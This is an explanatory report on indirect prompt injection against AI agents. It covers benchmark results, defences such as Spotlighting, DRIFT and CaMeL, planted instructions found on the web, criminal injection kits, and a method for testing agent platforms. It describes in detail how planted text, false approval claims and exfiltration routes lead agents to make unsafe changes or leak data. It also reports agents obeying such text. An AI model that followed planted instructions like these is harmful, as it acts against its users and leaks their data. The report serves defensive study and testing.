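Agents that maintain computer networks read text from many people and machines. A support ticket may come from a stranger, and a log may contain lines copied from a compromised computer. In *NetInjectBench*, Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in tickets, logs, alerts, technical guides and staff chat messages, then recorded which tool the agent chose. An attack succeeded if the agent chose an unsafe action, usually an unapproved change to network settings.

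The team ran 80 attack scenarios on each of three open models, for 240 runs per defence. Half the scenarios were blunt orders to break the rules. The other half were more plausible and included false claims that a manager, a supplier or the security team had already approved the change.

| Defence | Blunt attacks that succeeded | Plausible attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 97.5% |
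| Warning in the prompt | 13.5% | 37.8% |
| Warning repeated after the outside text | 10.8% | 32.5% |
| Spotlighting | 8.3% | 28.3% |
| Second check by the same model, without the outside text | 5.0% | 15.0% |

All four defences helped a great deal, but plausible attacks still succeeded about three times as often as blunt ones. The emails in EchoLeak and ReLeak were plausible in a similar way.

The warning in the prompt remained weak when the text arrived in chat messages. This looks like another effect of the input channel, but the experiment can't establish that because the kind of attack also varied. The warning failed in 11 of the 12 runs where the attack sought confidential information about the network's layout, and at least some of those attacks came through chat messages. To separate the two explanations, the team would have had to test the same attack in a ticket, a log and a chat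 message, as Mishra and colleagues did with their four channels.

Attack success also depended on the model. With Spotlighting in place, attacks succeeded 48.8% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B and 1.3% of the time against Llama3.1-8B. A company that switched from Llama to Qwen would have been much less protected, even with the same defence.

Spotlighting had very different effects in two experiments on the same model, Mistral-7B. In the simulated bank, attacks succeeded 99.7% of the time with or without it. In network operations, it reduced the success rate from 92.5% to 5.0%. The bank agents worked through several steps while the network agents made a single choice, and the two teams may have worded Spotlighting's instructions differently. Neither result is a good guide to how well Spotlighting would work in a company's own agent.

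NetInjectBench used synthetic scenarios and tools that had no real effects. A check outside the model compared each proposed change with approval records and stopped all 240 attacks. This result assumes that attackers couldn't alter those records.

### Planted text that bends the user's task

In most of these experiments, the planted text tries to give the agent a new task. In the Amazon study *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) tested text that instead changes the result of the task the user asked for. They call this task tampering.

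In one case, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to base the refund on the marketplace's order record, which allows $899.99. The buyer's evidence claims $1,074.99. An agent that pays the higher amount has done the right kind of task with the right tool, but it has let the buyer set the refund amount, which the buyer had no authority to do.

Zhang and colleagues define prompt injection by this lack of authority, not by whether the text looks like an instruction. Under their definition, a buyer who lies about why an item needs a refund is spreading ordinary misinformation if the user asked only for the buyer's reason, but is carrying out an injection if the text tries to set the refund. This gives defenders something to check even when the text contains no command.

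The benchmark has 90 such cases, set in office work, software maintenance and a marketplace. For each case, the team wrote texts that argued for the same harmful result but each misstated something different. The team tested them on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. The table shows how often each type of text succeeded on average.

| What the planted text misstates | No defence | Spotlighting | Sandwich | DRIFT's content remover | Progent |
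|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 15.0% | 12.7% | 6.3% | 2.4% | 12.4% |
| The rule to apply | 21.2% | 19.0% | 10.9% | 5.4% | 18.6% |
| The consequences of an action | 13.7% | 12.0% | 7.9% | 2.7% | 12.0% |
| The actions available | 19.0% | 17.5% | 12.7% | 3.9% | 17.0% |
| The meaning of a record | 12.4% | 11.5% | 7.4% | 9.5% | 13.2% |
| The current facts | 18.6% | 18.9% | 15.8% | 12.1% | 18.1% |

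DRIFT's content remover uses a model to find and delete manipulative text before the agent reads it. It worked well against attacks on the agent's goal, which most resemble the commands in older tests, but much less well against false statements about records and facts. For the two agents the team examined more closely, the remover completely deleted 78 to 85% of the attacks on the goal but only 26 to 34% of the attacks on records and facts. Similarly, when the agents resisted an attack, they were most likely to identify it as manipulation if it targeted their goal.

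This gap remained when the team rewrote the attacks to make them harder for a detector to spot, and attacks on the goal were still among the easiest for DRIFT to catch. A false fact is hard to detect because it looks like the ordinary information an agent needs for its work.

Progent limits which tools an agent may call and with what values, using rules that a model writes for each task. It barely reduced the overall attack success rate, from 17.0% to 15.4%, because settling a dispute requires the refund tool and the right amount is unknown until the agent has read the records. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed from 95.3% to 74.9%. CaMeL, which tracks where each value came from, kept the success rate of every form of attack at or below 1.5%, but agents using it completed only 13.3% of ordinary tasks.

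Måløy's attack on Copilot for Word did this kind of damage by halving the figures in a report. He used hidden instructions, but these results suggest that a plain false statement in a source document could also do harm, and that a filter trained on commands would be more likely to miss it.

The benchmark's rates could be too low for real work, because every user request in it made clear which source should settle the question, and few employees are so precise. They could also be too high, because the team matched each attack to a task it could affect, whereas a real attacker has to guess what the user will ask for.

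### Figures from a developer, by type of work

Anthropic publishes separate attack success rates for the different environments in which an agent works, known as surfaces. According to VentureBeat, other developers didn't break down their results this way when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026.

Attack success rates differ widely between surfaces. VentureBeat reports that attacks on an earlier model, Opus 4.6, failed every time in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. For Opus 4.8, single attempts succeeded 7.0% of the time in coding, and the blog post *Anthropic Published a 31.5% Hijack Rate* gives 31.5% for browser use.

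Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the rate for Opus 4.8 from 7.0% to 2.1% in coding and from 31.5% to 0.5% in the browser. Coding, which had been the safer of the two, became about four times as risky as the browser. Customers who use the model without the same safeguards can't assume that the lower rates apply.

Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, did better still. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists coding, computer use and browser use as the areas where its resistance to prompt injection improved most. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, though a true failure rate of 2% could still produce no failures in a test of that size. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

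Comparing figures across model generations is risky because the tests differ. Anthropic reported a browser attack success rate of 8.0% for Opus 4.5 without safeguards, while *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's later results, gives 80.4% for Opus 4.6. The first figure is the share of individual attacks that succeeded. The second appears to be a share of 148 test scenarios, and an attacker who can retry needs only one success for a scenario to count. The higher figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model became ten times worse.

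Surfaces also differ from one another in more ways than the input channels in *TRACER* do. A browser agent and a coding agent read different text, have different tools and do different work. Anthropic's figures can help someone decide where to deploy a particular Claude model, but they don't isolate what makes one surface riskier than another.

### Why fixed sets of attacks overstate protection

Many experiments use attacks that researchers wrote before they chose the defence. *AgentDojo*, the collection that supplied the simulated bank, is a common source. In *AgentSentry*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) observed no successful attacks on *AgentDojo* with a defence that runs outside the model. They also tested adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows which defence is in place and revises the attack after each failure, much as people do when they try to get around a vendor's fix.

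By 2025, researchers had shown that this difference matters. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reported that stronger adaptive attacks bypassed defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. Shayoni and colleagues cite another 2025 paper, by Qiusi Zhan and colleagues, in which adaptive attacks bypassed several defences designed for agents.

More recent results are similar, although some defences retain much of their effectiveness. In *TRACER*, attacks in documents succeeded against the trained model 6.1% of the time with the original texts, 10.0% with new wording, and 23.8% when they targeted what the model had learned in training. The same targeted attacks succeeded against the untrained model 70.0% of the time. The training therefore gave real protection, but informed attackers succeeded nearly four times as often as the original score suggested. Mishra and colleagues add that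 stronger attacks might succeed even more often.

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 272,000 indirect prompt injection attempts by 464 people in a public competition. The attempts targeted 13 leading models running as agents that called tools, wrote code or operated computers. About 3% of the attempts succeeded, with rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

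The competition also produced 95 attacks that worked against a Qwen model but against none of the closed commercial models. Every commercial model would have scored perfectly on a fixed test of those 95 attacks, even though participants had compromised each model with other attacks. A vendor that checks a fix only with the reported attack has the same problem, because its fixed test contains just one attack.

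Tests with fixed sets of attacks also tend to run each attack once, while a real attacker can send many emails. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks in a Gray Swan test succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred.

If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

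$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.047$, this gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The observed rates were 33.6% and 63%, so the first figure is close but the second is far too high. Some test scenarios were evidently much harder to attack than others, so repeating the attempt helped less and less. Researchers therefore can't reliably predict a persistent attacker's success from a single-attempt score and have to measure repeated attempts directly.

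Repeated attempts can also get past safeguards. In the tests of Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface, the attack success rate by the 200th attempt was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Opus 4.5 has published attack success rates of 0.5% in the competition, 4.7% for one strong attempt, 8.0% for attacks in a browser without extra safeguards, and 63% after a hundred strong attempts. These don't contradict one another, because the attackers, tasks and numbers of attempts differed. The furniture company couldn't use any of them as the rate for its sales agent, since none of the tests used its enquiry form, customer records or combination of tools.

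## Attacks seen in the wild, and what disclosed cases leave out

Researchers, contestants and testers carried out the attacks in the disclosed cases and experiments. Whether criminals attack agents in the same way is a separate question, and the evidence on it comes in four levels:

1. **Planted text exists.** Someone has put an instruction for an AI where an agent might find it.
2. **An agent read it.** The text entered the context window of an agent doing real work.
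3. **An agent obeyed it.** The agent did what the text asked.
4. **It harmed someone.** For example, a customer's data reached a stranger.

Evidence for one level doesn't establish the next. If a visitor to the furniture company's site uses the comments box to ask for other customers' records, the comment proves only that someone planted text. The company would need its agent's logs to find out whether the agent read and obeyed it, and would then have to work out whether any records reached the visitor.

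### Planted instructions on the open web

In an April 2026 study, Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. Most of the phrases were variations on a few patterns, such as telling a model to disregard its instructions. The pages they searched covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They also searched Censys and Shodan, which scan machines connected to the internet and can find pages that the archive misses.

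The searches produced 31,206 matches. Two reviewers sorted them, because a tutorial about prompt injection contains the same phrases as an attack. They confirmed 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages, so about half the matches were false alarms. In the archive alone, roughly one page in 124,000 contained a planted instruction.

Some instructions had more than one purpose, so the numbers below add up to more than the total.

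| Purpose | Instructions | Typical request to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems | 8,894 | Return random numbers or nonsense |
| Protecting content | 4,093 | Don't reuse personal or copyrighted material |
| Detecting bots | 3,096 | Include a particular word in the response |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Drop the current task for another |
| Improving a reputation | 1,521 | Recommend a product or write a positive review |
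| Stealing information | 13 | Reveal hidden instructions or secrets |

Site owners wrote many of these instructions to try to keep AI systems away from their content. Thirteen instructions, fewer than one in a thousand, were written to obtain information, and nine of those were meant to obtain only the AI's own instructions.

The wording was repetitive, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the instructions, and 99% tried to replace the AI's current task. Khodayari and colleagues conclude that defenders could achieve a lot by targeting these templates. But the team found the instructions by searching for familiar phrases, so familiar wording was to be expected. The same search would probably have missed the emails in EchoLeak and ReLeak, which read like ordinary requests.

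About 87% of the instructions were invisible to a person viewing the page. Just over half were in HTTP headers, information that a web server sends with a page but a browser doesn't display. An agent that receives only the page's text would never read those.

The team also tested whether models would follow the instructions. They took 100 of the instructions and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, with each page in four forms, for 5,200 runs in all. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The highest rate was 8.0%, for small models given plain text without the page's code. That rate could understate the risk from text that a model does read, because the plain-text version would have left out any instruction in a header.

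Rates were lower when the models received more of the page's code, partly because some models couldn't handle the long input. When they were given the complete server response, 25.8% of runs ended in an error. In six runs, a model recognised the injection and followed it anyway, much as Copilot Studio flagged Capsule's request in ShareLeak and still sent the data.

These models had no tools, and the team didn't test any deployed agent. The study is good evidence that planted text exists, but it doesn't show that a working agent read or followed any of it.

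### Signs of more serious attackers

Google searched several editions of the same archive for known phrases, used its Gemini model to judge which matches looked out of place, and had people check the results. It found mostly pranks, attempts to promote websites and attempts to keep AI agents away. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the underlying counts, so the rise could have been from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

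Google also saw no significant use of the data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025. This suggests that criminals weren't yet routinely using disclosed attacks, at least on public web pages.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a scam page selling "military glasses" that contained hidden instructions telling an AI ad checker to approve it. The page contained 24 injection attempts, hidden and worded in different ways. Unit 42 calls this the first real-world "bypass" of an AI ad review, but acknowledges that it knows of no confirmed success against a deployed ad checker. The scammer may therefore have only attempted a bypass.

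Other firms have found text planted for criminal purposes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that Zscaler documented, one built around fake software documentation and the other around a fake cryptocurrency service. The attackers first raised their sites' search rankings so that agents were more likely to find them, but a high ranking doesn't prove that any agent visited.

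Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that Forcepoint found ten instructions whose aims included committing fraud, destroying data and stealing access keys. Forcepoint's Mayur Sewani said that the damage depends on the agent's privileges, and that a browser assistant that can only summarise is low-risk.

### Injection tools for sale

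*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents. The article is based on *Notes from Underground*, published in July by Proofpoint, a company that sells email security. Proofpoint found advertisements on closed criminal forums for software that produces emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. Subscriptions started at about $150 a month.

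The calendar tool is worrying because an invitation can appear in someone's calendar before they accept it. An agent asked to summarise the week's meetings could read the planted text even if the person never opened the invitation. Some of the other products may not work. For example, Proofpoint doubts that an agent would act on an instruction in one of the PDFs, because of where the tool put the text in the file.

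Underhill's headline overstates this evidence. Proofpoint calls the techniques "still experimental" and writes that most reporting on prompt injection still comes from research and speculation. It had not yet seen attackers use hidden text in emails regularly or on a large scale, which carries some weight because the company's business includes inspecting email. Proofpoint thinks this is because criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well.

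### The findings on the four-level scale

| Evidence | Planted text exists | An agent read it | An agent obeyed it | It harmed someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web scan by Khodayari and colleagues | Yes | Not shown | Only models in a laboratory, in 1.6% of runs | Not shown |
| Web scan by Google | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Scam advertisement found by Unit 42 | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
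| Tools found by Proofpoint | Samples and advertisements | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Disclosed cases such as ShareLeak and ReLeak | Yes, planted by researchers | Yes, in tests | Yes, in tests | No known victims |

The planted text on the web mostly asked for nonsense, while the researchers who stole data used carefully written emails and form entries, so the rows together don't show that criminals are stealing data this way. The web scans couldn't have found emails or form entries like those, because nobody publishes an archive of companies' inboxes and form submissions. The channels that matter most in the disclosed cases are therefore the hardest for outsiders to observe.

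### How much "no evidence of exploitation" proves

Microsoft said that nobody had exploited EchoLeak, and Cato knew of no customers affected by ReLeak. How reassuring such statements are depends on the chance that someone would have noticed an attack. Call this chance $d$, and suppose that nobody reports an attack that didn't happen. By Bayes' rule, hearing of no attack changes the odds that one took place as follows:

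$$\text{odds afterwards} = \text{odds beforehand} \times (1-d)$$

Suppose a security team puts the probability of an attack at 20%, then hears of none. If someone would have noticed an attack nine times in ten, the probability falls to about 2%, but if someone would have noticed only one time in ten, it falls only to about 18%.

A customer is unlikely to notice an attack that runs on a vendor's servers, as ZombieAgent and two of the ReLeak attacks did. Radware (2026) reports that ZombieAgent left nothing in the logs of the customer's computers, so a customer who found nothing in its own records would have very little evidence that it had not been attacked.

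The vendor's statement deserves more weight than the customer's because the vendor is better placed to look for signs of an attack. It would deserve even more if the vendor explained which records it had searched and how far back they went. If the vendor had kept the relevant logs for only 30 days, it couldn't rule out an attack three months earlier.

When a vendor fixes a flaw on its own servers, researchers can't compare the old and new versions to work out what changed, as they can with software installed on customers' computers. Customers also have no update to install that might prompt them to check for past attacks. Vendors choose what to disclose, and two of the ReLeak flaws still had no public CVE details when Cato published. Nobody outside these companies knows how many similar flaws they have fixed without an announcement.

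Researchers also skew the record by favouring well-known products. Zenity chose its Copilot Studio target because Microsoft had promoted the original agent, and a flaw in ChatGPT or Copilot attracts far more attention than one in a little-known product. A small platform with no disclosed flaws may be secure, or nobody may have tested it. The long list of Copilot cases therefore doesn't show that Copilot is less secure than its competitors.

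At least one of these biases should make attacks more likely to be reported, because security firms would gain a lot of publicity from documenting a real theft through one of these flaws. Yet their accounts of EchoLeak, ReLeak and ZombieAgent name no victims. This is some evidence against widespread, easily noticed theft, but little evidence against a few attacks that are hard to detect.

### A mistaken report of data theft

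According to the OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT*, "incidents of data theft had already occurred" before OpenAI fixed the vulnerability in December 2025. The text is labelled "AI generated", and a notice on the page says not to present it as the OECD's official view.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* doesn't support the claim. It describes demonstrations by Radware's researchers and names no victims, and its timeline, from the first report to OpenAI's fix, includes no criminal attack. The claim in the AI-generated text probably came from mistaking these demonstrations for real thefts. Radware's subtitle, which says the new vulnerabilities "Let Data Theft Continue", may have contributed to the mistake.

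In Radware's press release, the company's Pascal Geenens similarly describes a "dangerous blind spot that attackers are already exploiting". He gives no example, and the legal notice at the end lists his statement as forward-looking, a term described there as covering future events, so readers can't treat it as a report of an attack.

This mistake could spread, because the OECD monitor classes ZombieAgent, a laboratory demonstration, as an incident in which harm occurred. Anyone who counted the monitor's entries to measure real attacks would count it as a theft. Before repeating a claim from a machine-written summary, a writer should look in the original source for a victim, a date and someone who confirmed the loss, a check the ZombieAgent entry fails.

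### Whether attackers switch channels after a fix

No published field data appear to show an attacker switching to another input or exfiltration channel after a vendor's fix. Researchers made all the known switches, including ZombieAgent. Radware's technical account confirms that OpenAI had already introduced its rule against changing web addresses, in order to block earlier attacks of this kind.

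The 24 attempts in Unit 42's example come closest to this behaviour in the wild. The scammer tried several ways of hiding the text without waiting for one to fail, so if an AI company blocked one, another might still work, even if the scammer didn't know about the fix. Proofpoint's findings suggest a similar risk, because a criminal who can generate emails, PDFs and calendar invitations could easily switch between them. But Proofpoint doesn't report anyone doing so in response to a fix.

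Most of the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found seem to change little. They took the pages that contained such instructions in October 2025 and looked up older copies. Of the copies from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained a planted instruction. However, a site owner trying to deter AI crawlers has no reason to react when Microsoft fixes Copilot, so these pages aren't a good guide to how a data thief would behave.

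To observe an attacker switching input channels after a fix, researchers would need successive versions of the attacker's text and the date of the fix it was meant to evade. Repeated scans could supply the versions for public web pages, but vendors often don't publish when or how they changed a product. Vendors probably hold both kinds of record for emails and forms. Microsoft and Salesforce could help show whether attackers switch channels by publishing how many injection attempts they detected through each one before and after a fix.

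## How to test an agent-building platform before and after a fix

Outsiders can't yet tell whether attackers switch channels after a fix, but an organisation can test other channels itself before an attacker tries them. It needs a list of every way text can reach its agent and every way data can leave. Testers without such a list tend to rerun the attack described in the security notice, the one the vendor designed its fix to stop.

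*AI security testing*, a free guide from the software security nonprofit OWASP, advises testers to list every outside input before they attack anything, and to report whatever they leave untested as a finding. The list also has to include exfiltration channels, because many of the disclosed fixes fell short by missing one.

### The channel inventory

| Question | Entries that a quick list tends to miss |
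|---|---|
| What text reaches the model? | Search fields, text in links, tool descriptions, stored memory, hidden text in documents |
| Who can write it? | Outsiders who can share a file, contributors to a trusted web page, the provider of a tool |
| What can contact an outside server? | The user's browser, services that fetch images or preview links, software that processes new files, code in a sandbox, internet address lookups |
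| Which actions run without approval? | Messages the agent sends to its own user, files it saves, web pages it opens |

Testers can easily miss channels that are on by default. A platform may turn on web search or memory for every new agent, and the employee who built the agent may never have opened that setting. Other channels, such as the retailer's search field that Rein said had weaker filtering than the chat box, are easy to miss because they don't look like ways to give the agent input.

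The most reliable way to find an agent's inputs is to read what the software puts in the context window, if the platform's logs show it. Testers can also question the agent. Varonis learned of an undocumented link setting from Copilot's refusals, a technique the firm called "meta-hacking", according to TechRadar. An agent's answers are only leads, though, because a model can invent a setting or leave one out.

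To find exfiltration channels, testers can put a harmless address that points to their own server in each kind of output the agent produces, such as an answer, an email or a saved file. The server's log then shows which systems contact it, including any background service that nobody thought of as part of the agent.

These checks are necessary even when the documentation describes a safeguard. Microsoft's documentation said that Copilot's sandbox had no outgoing traffic and that Copilot Cowork asked before sending messages, but researchers found exceptions to both.

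### A safe copy of the agent

The tests should run on an isolated copy of the agent with no real customer data. OWASP recommends using the same model version, instructions, tools, permissions and settings as the live system, and sending test text through the same filters. A test that sends text straight to the model would bypass any filters that protect the live agent and miss flaws in the software around the model.

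The furniture company could fill its copy with invented customers and give each record a unique string of characters as a marker. It could direct the agent's email to a test inbox and run a small web server to stand in for the attacker's. If a marker reaches the inbox or the server, data has leaked. The copy's network has to allow requests to that server, or every exfiltration channel will look closed.

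Each test needs its own marker so that data arriving late can be traced to the right test. In the ReLeak attack that used generated files, data left up to eight minutes after the conversation ended, so a tester who stopped watching when the agent replied would have recorded a pass.

Markers don't catch every leak. ZombieAgent leaked data through ChatGPT's choice of which prebuilt URLs to open, so none of them would have contained a marker. Testers can detect this kind of leak by running the same case with two different secrets and comparing the external requests. They need to run each version many times, since a model's behaviour also varies by chance. If the requests change consistently with the secret, they reveal something about it.

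Before attacking, testers should confirm that each control works in ordinary use. Otherwise, as OWASP points out, they can't tell whether an attack defeated the control or whether it never worked. For each attack, they should record separately whether the text reached the model, whether the agent attempted the action, whether software stopped it and whether the marker arrived.

If a planted document has no effect, the agent may have resisted it, or its search may never have retrieved it. Recording retrieval and the agent's response separately keeps testers from mistaking a failed search for a working defence. OWASP therefore recommends loading the document by the normal route and checking that a search finds it before testing whether the model follows its instructions. It also recommends planting text in documents that don't rank first, because some search methods can retrieve unexpected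 passages.

Testers can check permissions without involving the model. They send a forbidden tool call directly to the software that is supposed to refuse it. For example, they might request one customer's record while the agent is handling an enquiry from someone else. If the software returns the record, only the model's judgement was protecting it.

To test stored memory, testers have to plant an injection in one conversation, close that conversation and look for effects in later ones. They should also clear the memory between unrelated tests, or one test can alter the next. Chu reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark among them for attacks that persist across sessions, so an organisation can't rely on a standard test set.

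### From 72 combinations to 24

Suppose the furniture company's inventory has six input channels, the five from before plus stored memory. The agent can still send data out by email, image, link or saved file. The platform offers three approval settings: no approval, approval for anything sent to an outsider ("outsiders"), and approval for every action ("all"). That gives 6 × 4 × 3 = 72 combinations.

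Software testers often shorten such a list with pairwise testing, in which any two values from different factors appear together in at least one test. The method assumes that one or two particular settings are enough to trigger most faults. Each cell in this table is one test and gives the approval setting to use.

| Input channel | Email | Image | Link | Saved file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enquiry form | None | Outsiders | All | None |
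| Incoming email | Outsiders | All | None | Outsiders |
| Shared document | All | None | Outsiders | All |
| Web page | None | Outsiders | All | None |
| Delivery-tracking result | Outsiders | All | None | Outsiders |
| Stored memory | All | None | Outsiders | All |

The table's 24 tests cover all 54 pairs: 24 of an input with an exfiltration channel, 18 of an input with an approval setting, and 12 of an exfiltration channel with an approval setting. A smaller set would miss some pairs, because each of the 24 pairs of input and exfiltration channel needs its own test.

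Pairwise testing can miss a fault that appears only when three particular values occur together. The tests in the table cover the route from a shared document to email only when every action requires approval. All 24 tests could therefore pass even if a planted document could make the agent email customer records whenever approval was off.

Approval settings make this gap worse because a test that passes with approval on shows little about the same route with approval off, which will usually be more exposed. A better plan is to test all 24 routes without approval, then test each of the six inputs once under each of the other settings, rotating through the exfiltration channels. This takes 36 tests, half the full number, and still covers every pair.

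Every test in the table uses one input, so neither plan covers an attack that uses two. One version of ZombieAgent, for example, planted rules through a shared file and then took its instructions from an email. The table also covers only theft, so the company needs a further test for each input to check whether planted text can change a record. Måløy's planted text did this when it made Copilot halve the figures in a report.

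The furniture company has only 72 combinations, so it could test them all, but each one needs several wordings and many runs. If each run takes a minute and the runs are done one after another, 100 runs of every combination would take 120 hours, compared with 60 hours for the 36-test plan. A platform vendor has far more connectors, so testing every combination would take even longer.

### What a clean result can show

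Because a model's output varies between runs, one failed attack is weak evidence of safety. OWASP asks testers to report how often an attack worked, not just whether the agent passed. That rate needs a margin of error, even when it is zero.

If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent run, the chance of no success in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

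$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 100 runs, $p$ is about 3%. If the true rate were 3%, about one 100-run test in 20 would still record no successful attacks. The right-hand column below shows what an attacker could achieve at the highest plausible rate.

| Runs without a success | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
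|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Nearly 100% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

The second row shows 95% because the attacker makes as many attempts as the tester made clean runs. However many runs that is, the result can't rule out a 95% chance that at least one attempt succeeds. To limit that chance to 10%, the tester needs about 28 clean runs for every attempt the attacker might make. An attacker can send 100 emails for almost nothing, so testing the email route to this standard would take more than 2,800 clean runs.

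Combining results across routes can make the platform look safer than it is. If no attack succeeds in 100 runs on each of the 24 routes, the company has 2,400 clean runs, and the average success rate is plausibly no higher than 0.12%. But that average would also fit a 3% rate on one route and zero on the other 23, and an attacker who found the weak route would succeed about 3% of the time.

Averages across different goals have the same problem. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports an average success rate of 57% across five malicious tasks. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to an untrusted recipient to stealing and deleting a user's files. NIST recommends examining each task separately, because a low success rate for a very damaging task can matter more than a high rate for a trivial one.

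These calculations assume that runs are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is often untrue in real tests. Suppose the company writes ten versions of a planted comment and runs each ten times. If each version either always works or always fails, the 100 runs provide only as much evidence as ten. Even if all of them fail, up to 26% of similar versions might still work. Most agents will fall between this extreme and full independence, so testers usually learn more from trying new wordings than from repeating an old one.

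Assuming that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed can also exaggerate the danger. When NIST tried each of its five tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. It would have risen to nearly 100% if every attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success. The tasks evidently differed in difficulty, as the scenarios in the Opus 4.5 tests seem to have done. The average would be 80% if four tasks eventually succeeded and one never did.

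The formula also doesn't account for real attackers learning from failures, which raises their chances on later attempts, or for a vendor that notices repeated attempts and may block them. The 3% figure is therefore best read as a limit on what 100 clean runs can show about the attacks tested, not as a forecast.

### Retesting after a fix

Testers need to measure how often an attack works before the vendor fixes it, because on a hosted platform the old version disappears when the vendor updates its servers. The simplest version of the ShadowLeak attack worked only about half the time, so a single failed retry after the fix would have been weak evidence that the fix worked.

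The number of retests needed depends on how often the attack worked before the fix. If it worked half the time, five failures in a row are enough to conclude at 95% confidence that its success rate has fallen. If it worked only 5% of the time, the tester needs 59 failures in a row. Neither result shows that the rate is now zero.

Once the original attack has failed often enough, testers change one thing at a time.

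| Test after the fix | What a successful attack would show |
|---|---|
| The original attack | The fix failed or hasn't reached this agent |
| The same request in new words | The fix depends on wording |
| The same text through every other input channel | The fix covers only some inputs |
| The same goal through every other exfiltration channel | The fix covers only some ways out |
| The same attack on related products | The vendor fixed one product and left another exposed |
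| Ordinary work | A failure here means the fix blocks legitimate requests |

Suppose the furniture company's vendor fixes an attack that entered through the enquiry form and sent data out by email. The agent has six inputs and four exfiltration channels, which makes 24 possible routes. Testing the original route, plus every route that changes only the input or only the channel, covers nine of them. The other 15 change both. They are worth testing too, because the vendor may have protected the form and the email tool separately while leaving a route such as document to saved file unprotected.

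Testers' rewordings should include requests that look like normal work, as the ReLeak emails did. Copilot would have passed a retest that used only blunt commands. OWASP adds that the effort needed to find a working variation should have little influence on the estimated risk, because tools make variations easy to produce.

Developers shouldn't see every test, because they may adjust the fix until it passes those tests without making it work more widely. A separate team could give them the form and email tests and keep the document and memory tests for the final check. Developers still need to know that the document and memory channels exist to protect them, so the team should hide only the test texts and interim results. Once developers have seen either, the team has to replace those tests. *TRACER* gives a reason to hold back whole channels, not just wordings, because its models resisted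 attacks much better in channels used for training than in others.

A fix also has to leave the agent useful. An agent that ignored every comment would be safe from planted comments but couldn't do tasks that require reading comments. The ordinary test set should include awkward but legitimate requests, such as a customer asking for the reply to go to a colleague as well. If an agent completes 95 of 100 tasks before a fix and 90 afterwards, chance could explain the difference. Running the same tasks several times before and after the fix makes a real drop easier to see.

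The tests need repeating after any change to the model, a connector, a permission or a filter. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) reports that seven of the 53 agent projects in an OWASP survey shipped updates daily or faster, and that one averaged a release every eight hours. More than half of those projects were coding agents, so business platforms may change less often. But no team could run thousands of tests by hand every eight hours. A short automated set, covering attacks that succeeded before and the most damaging routes, could run after every update, and the full set after larger changes.

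### Automated attackers

Researchers increasingly use AI agents to write the tests, as Cato did for ReLeak. Infosecurity Magazine calls this "agentic red-teaming". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find weaknesses, on its owner's behalf or at least for its benefit. The number of Cato's failed attempts isn't public, so we can't tell from its results how efficient the search was.

One practitioner can do something similar on a small scale. *Building an Indirect Prompt Injection Workflow* (Guy, 2026) describes building a basic chatbot, attacking it, adding defences and testing how well they worked. OpenAI's coding agent Codex generated, ran and refined the injections, while Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 models powered the target. An organisation that already uses a coding agent could follow the same cycle on its own test copy.

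Model developers use automated tests as well. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the figures for Opus 4.5 over one, ten and a hundred attempts came from adaptive red-teaming of coding agents with Gray Swan's Shade system. These figures don't show how well an agent built on a business platform would resist malicious text in a lead form.

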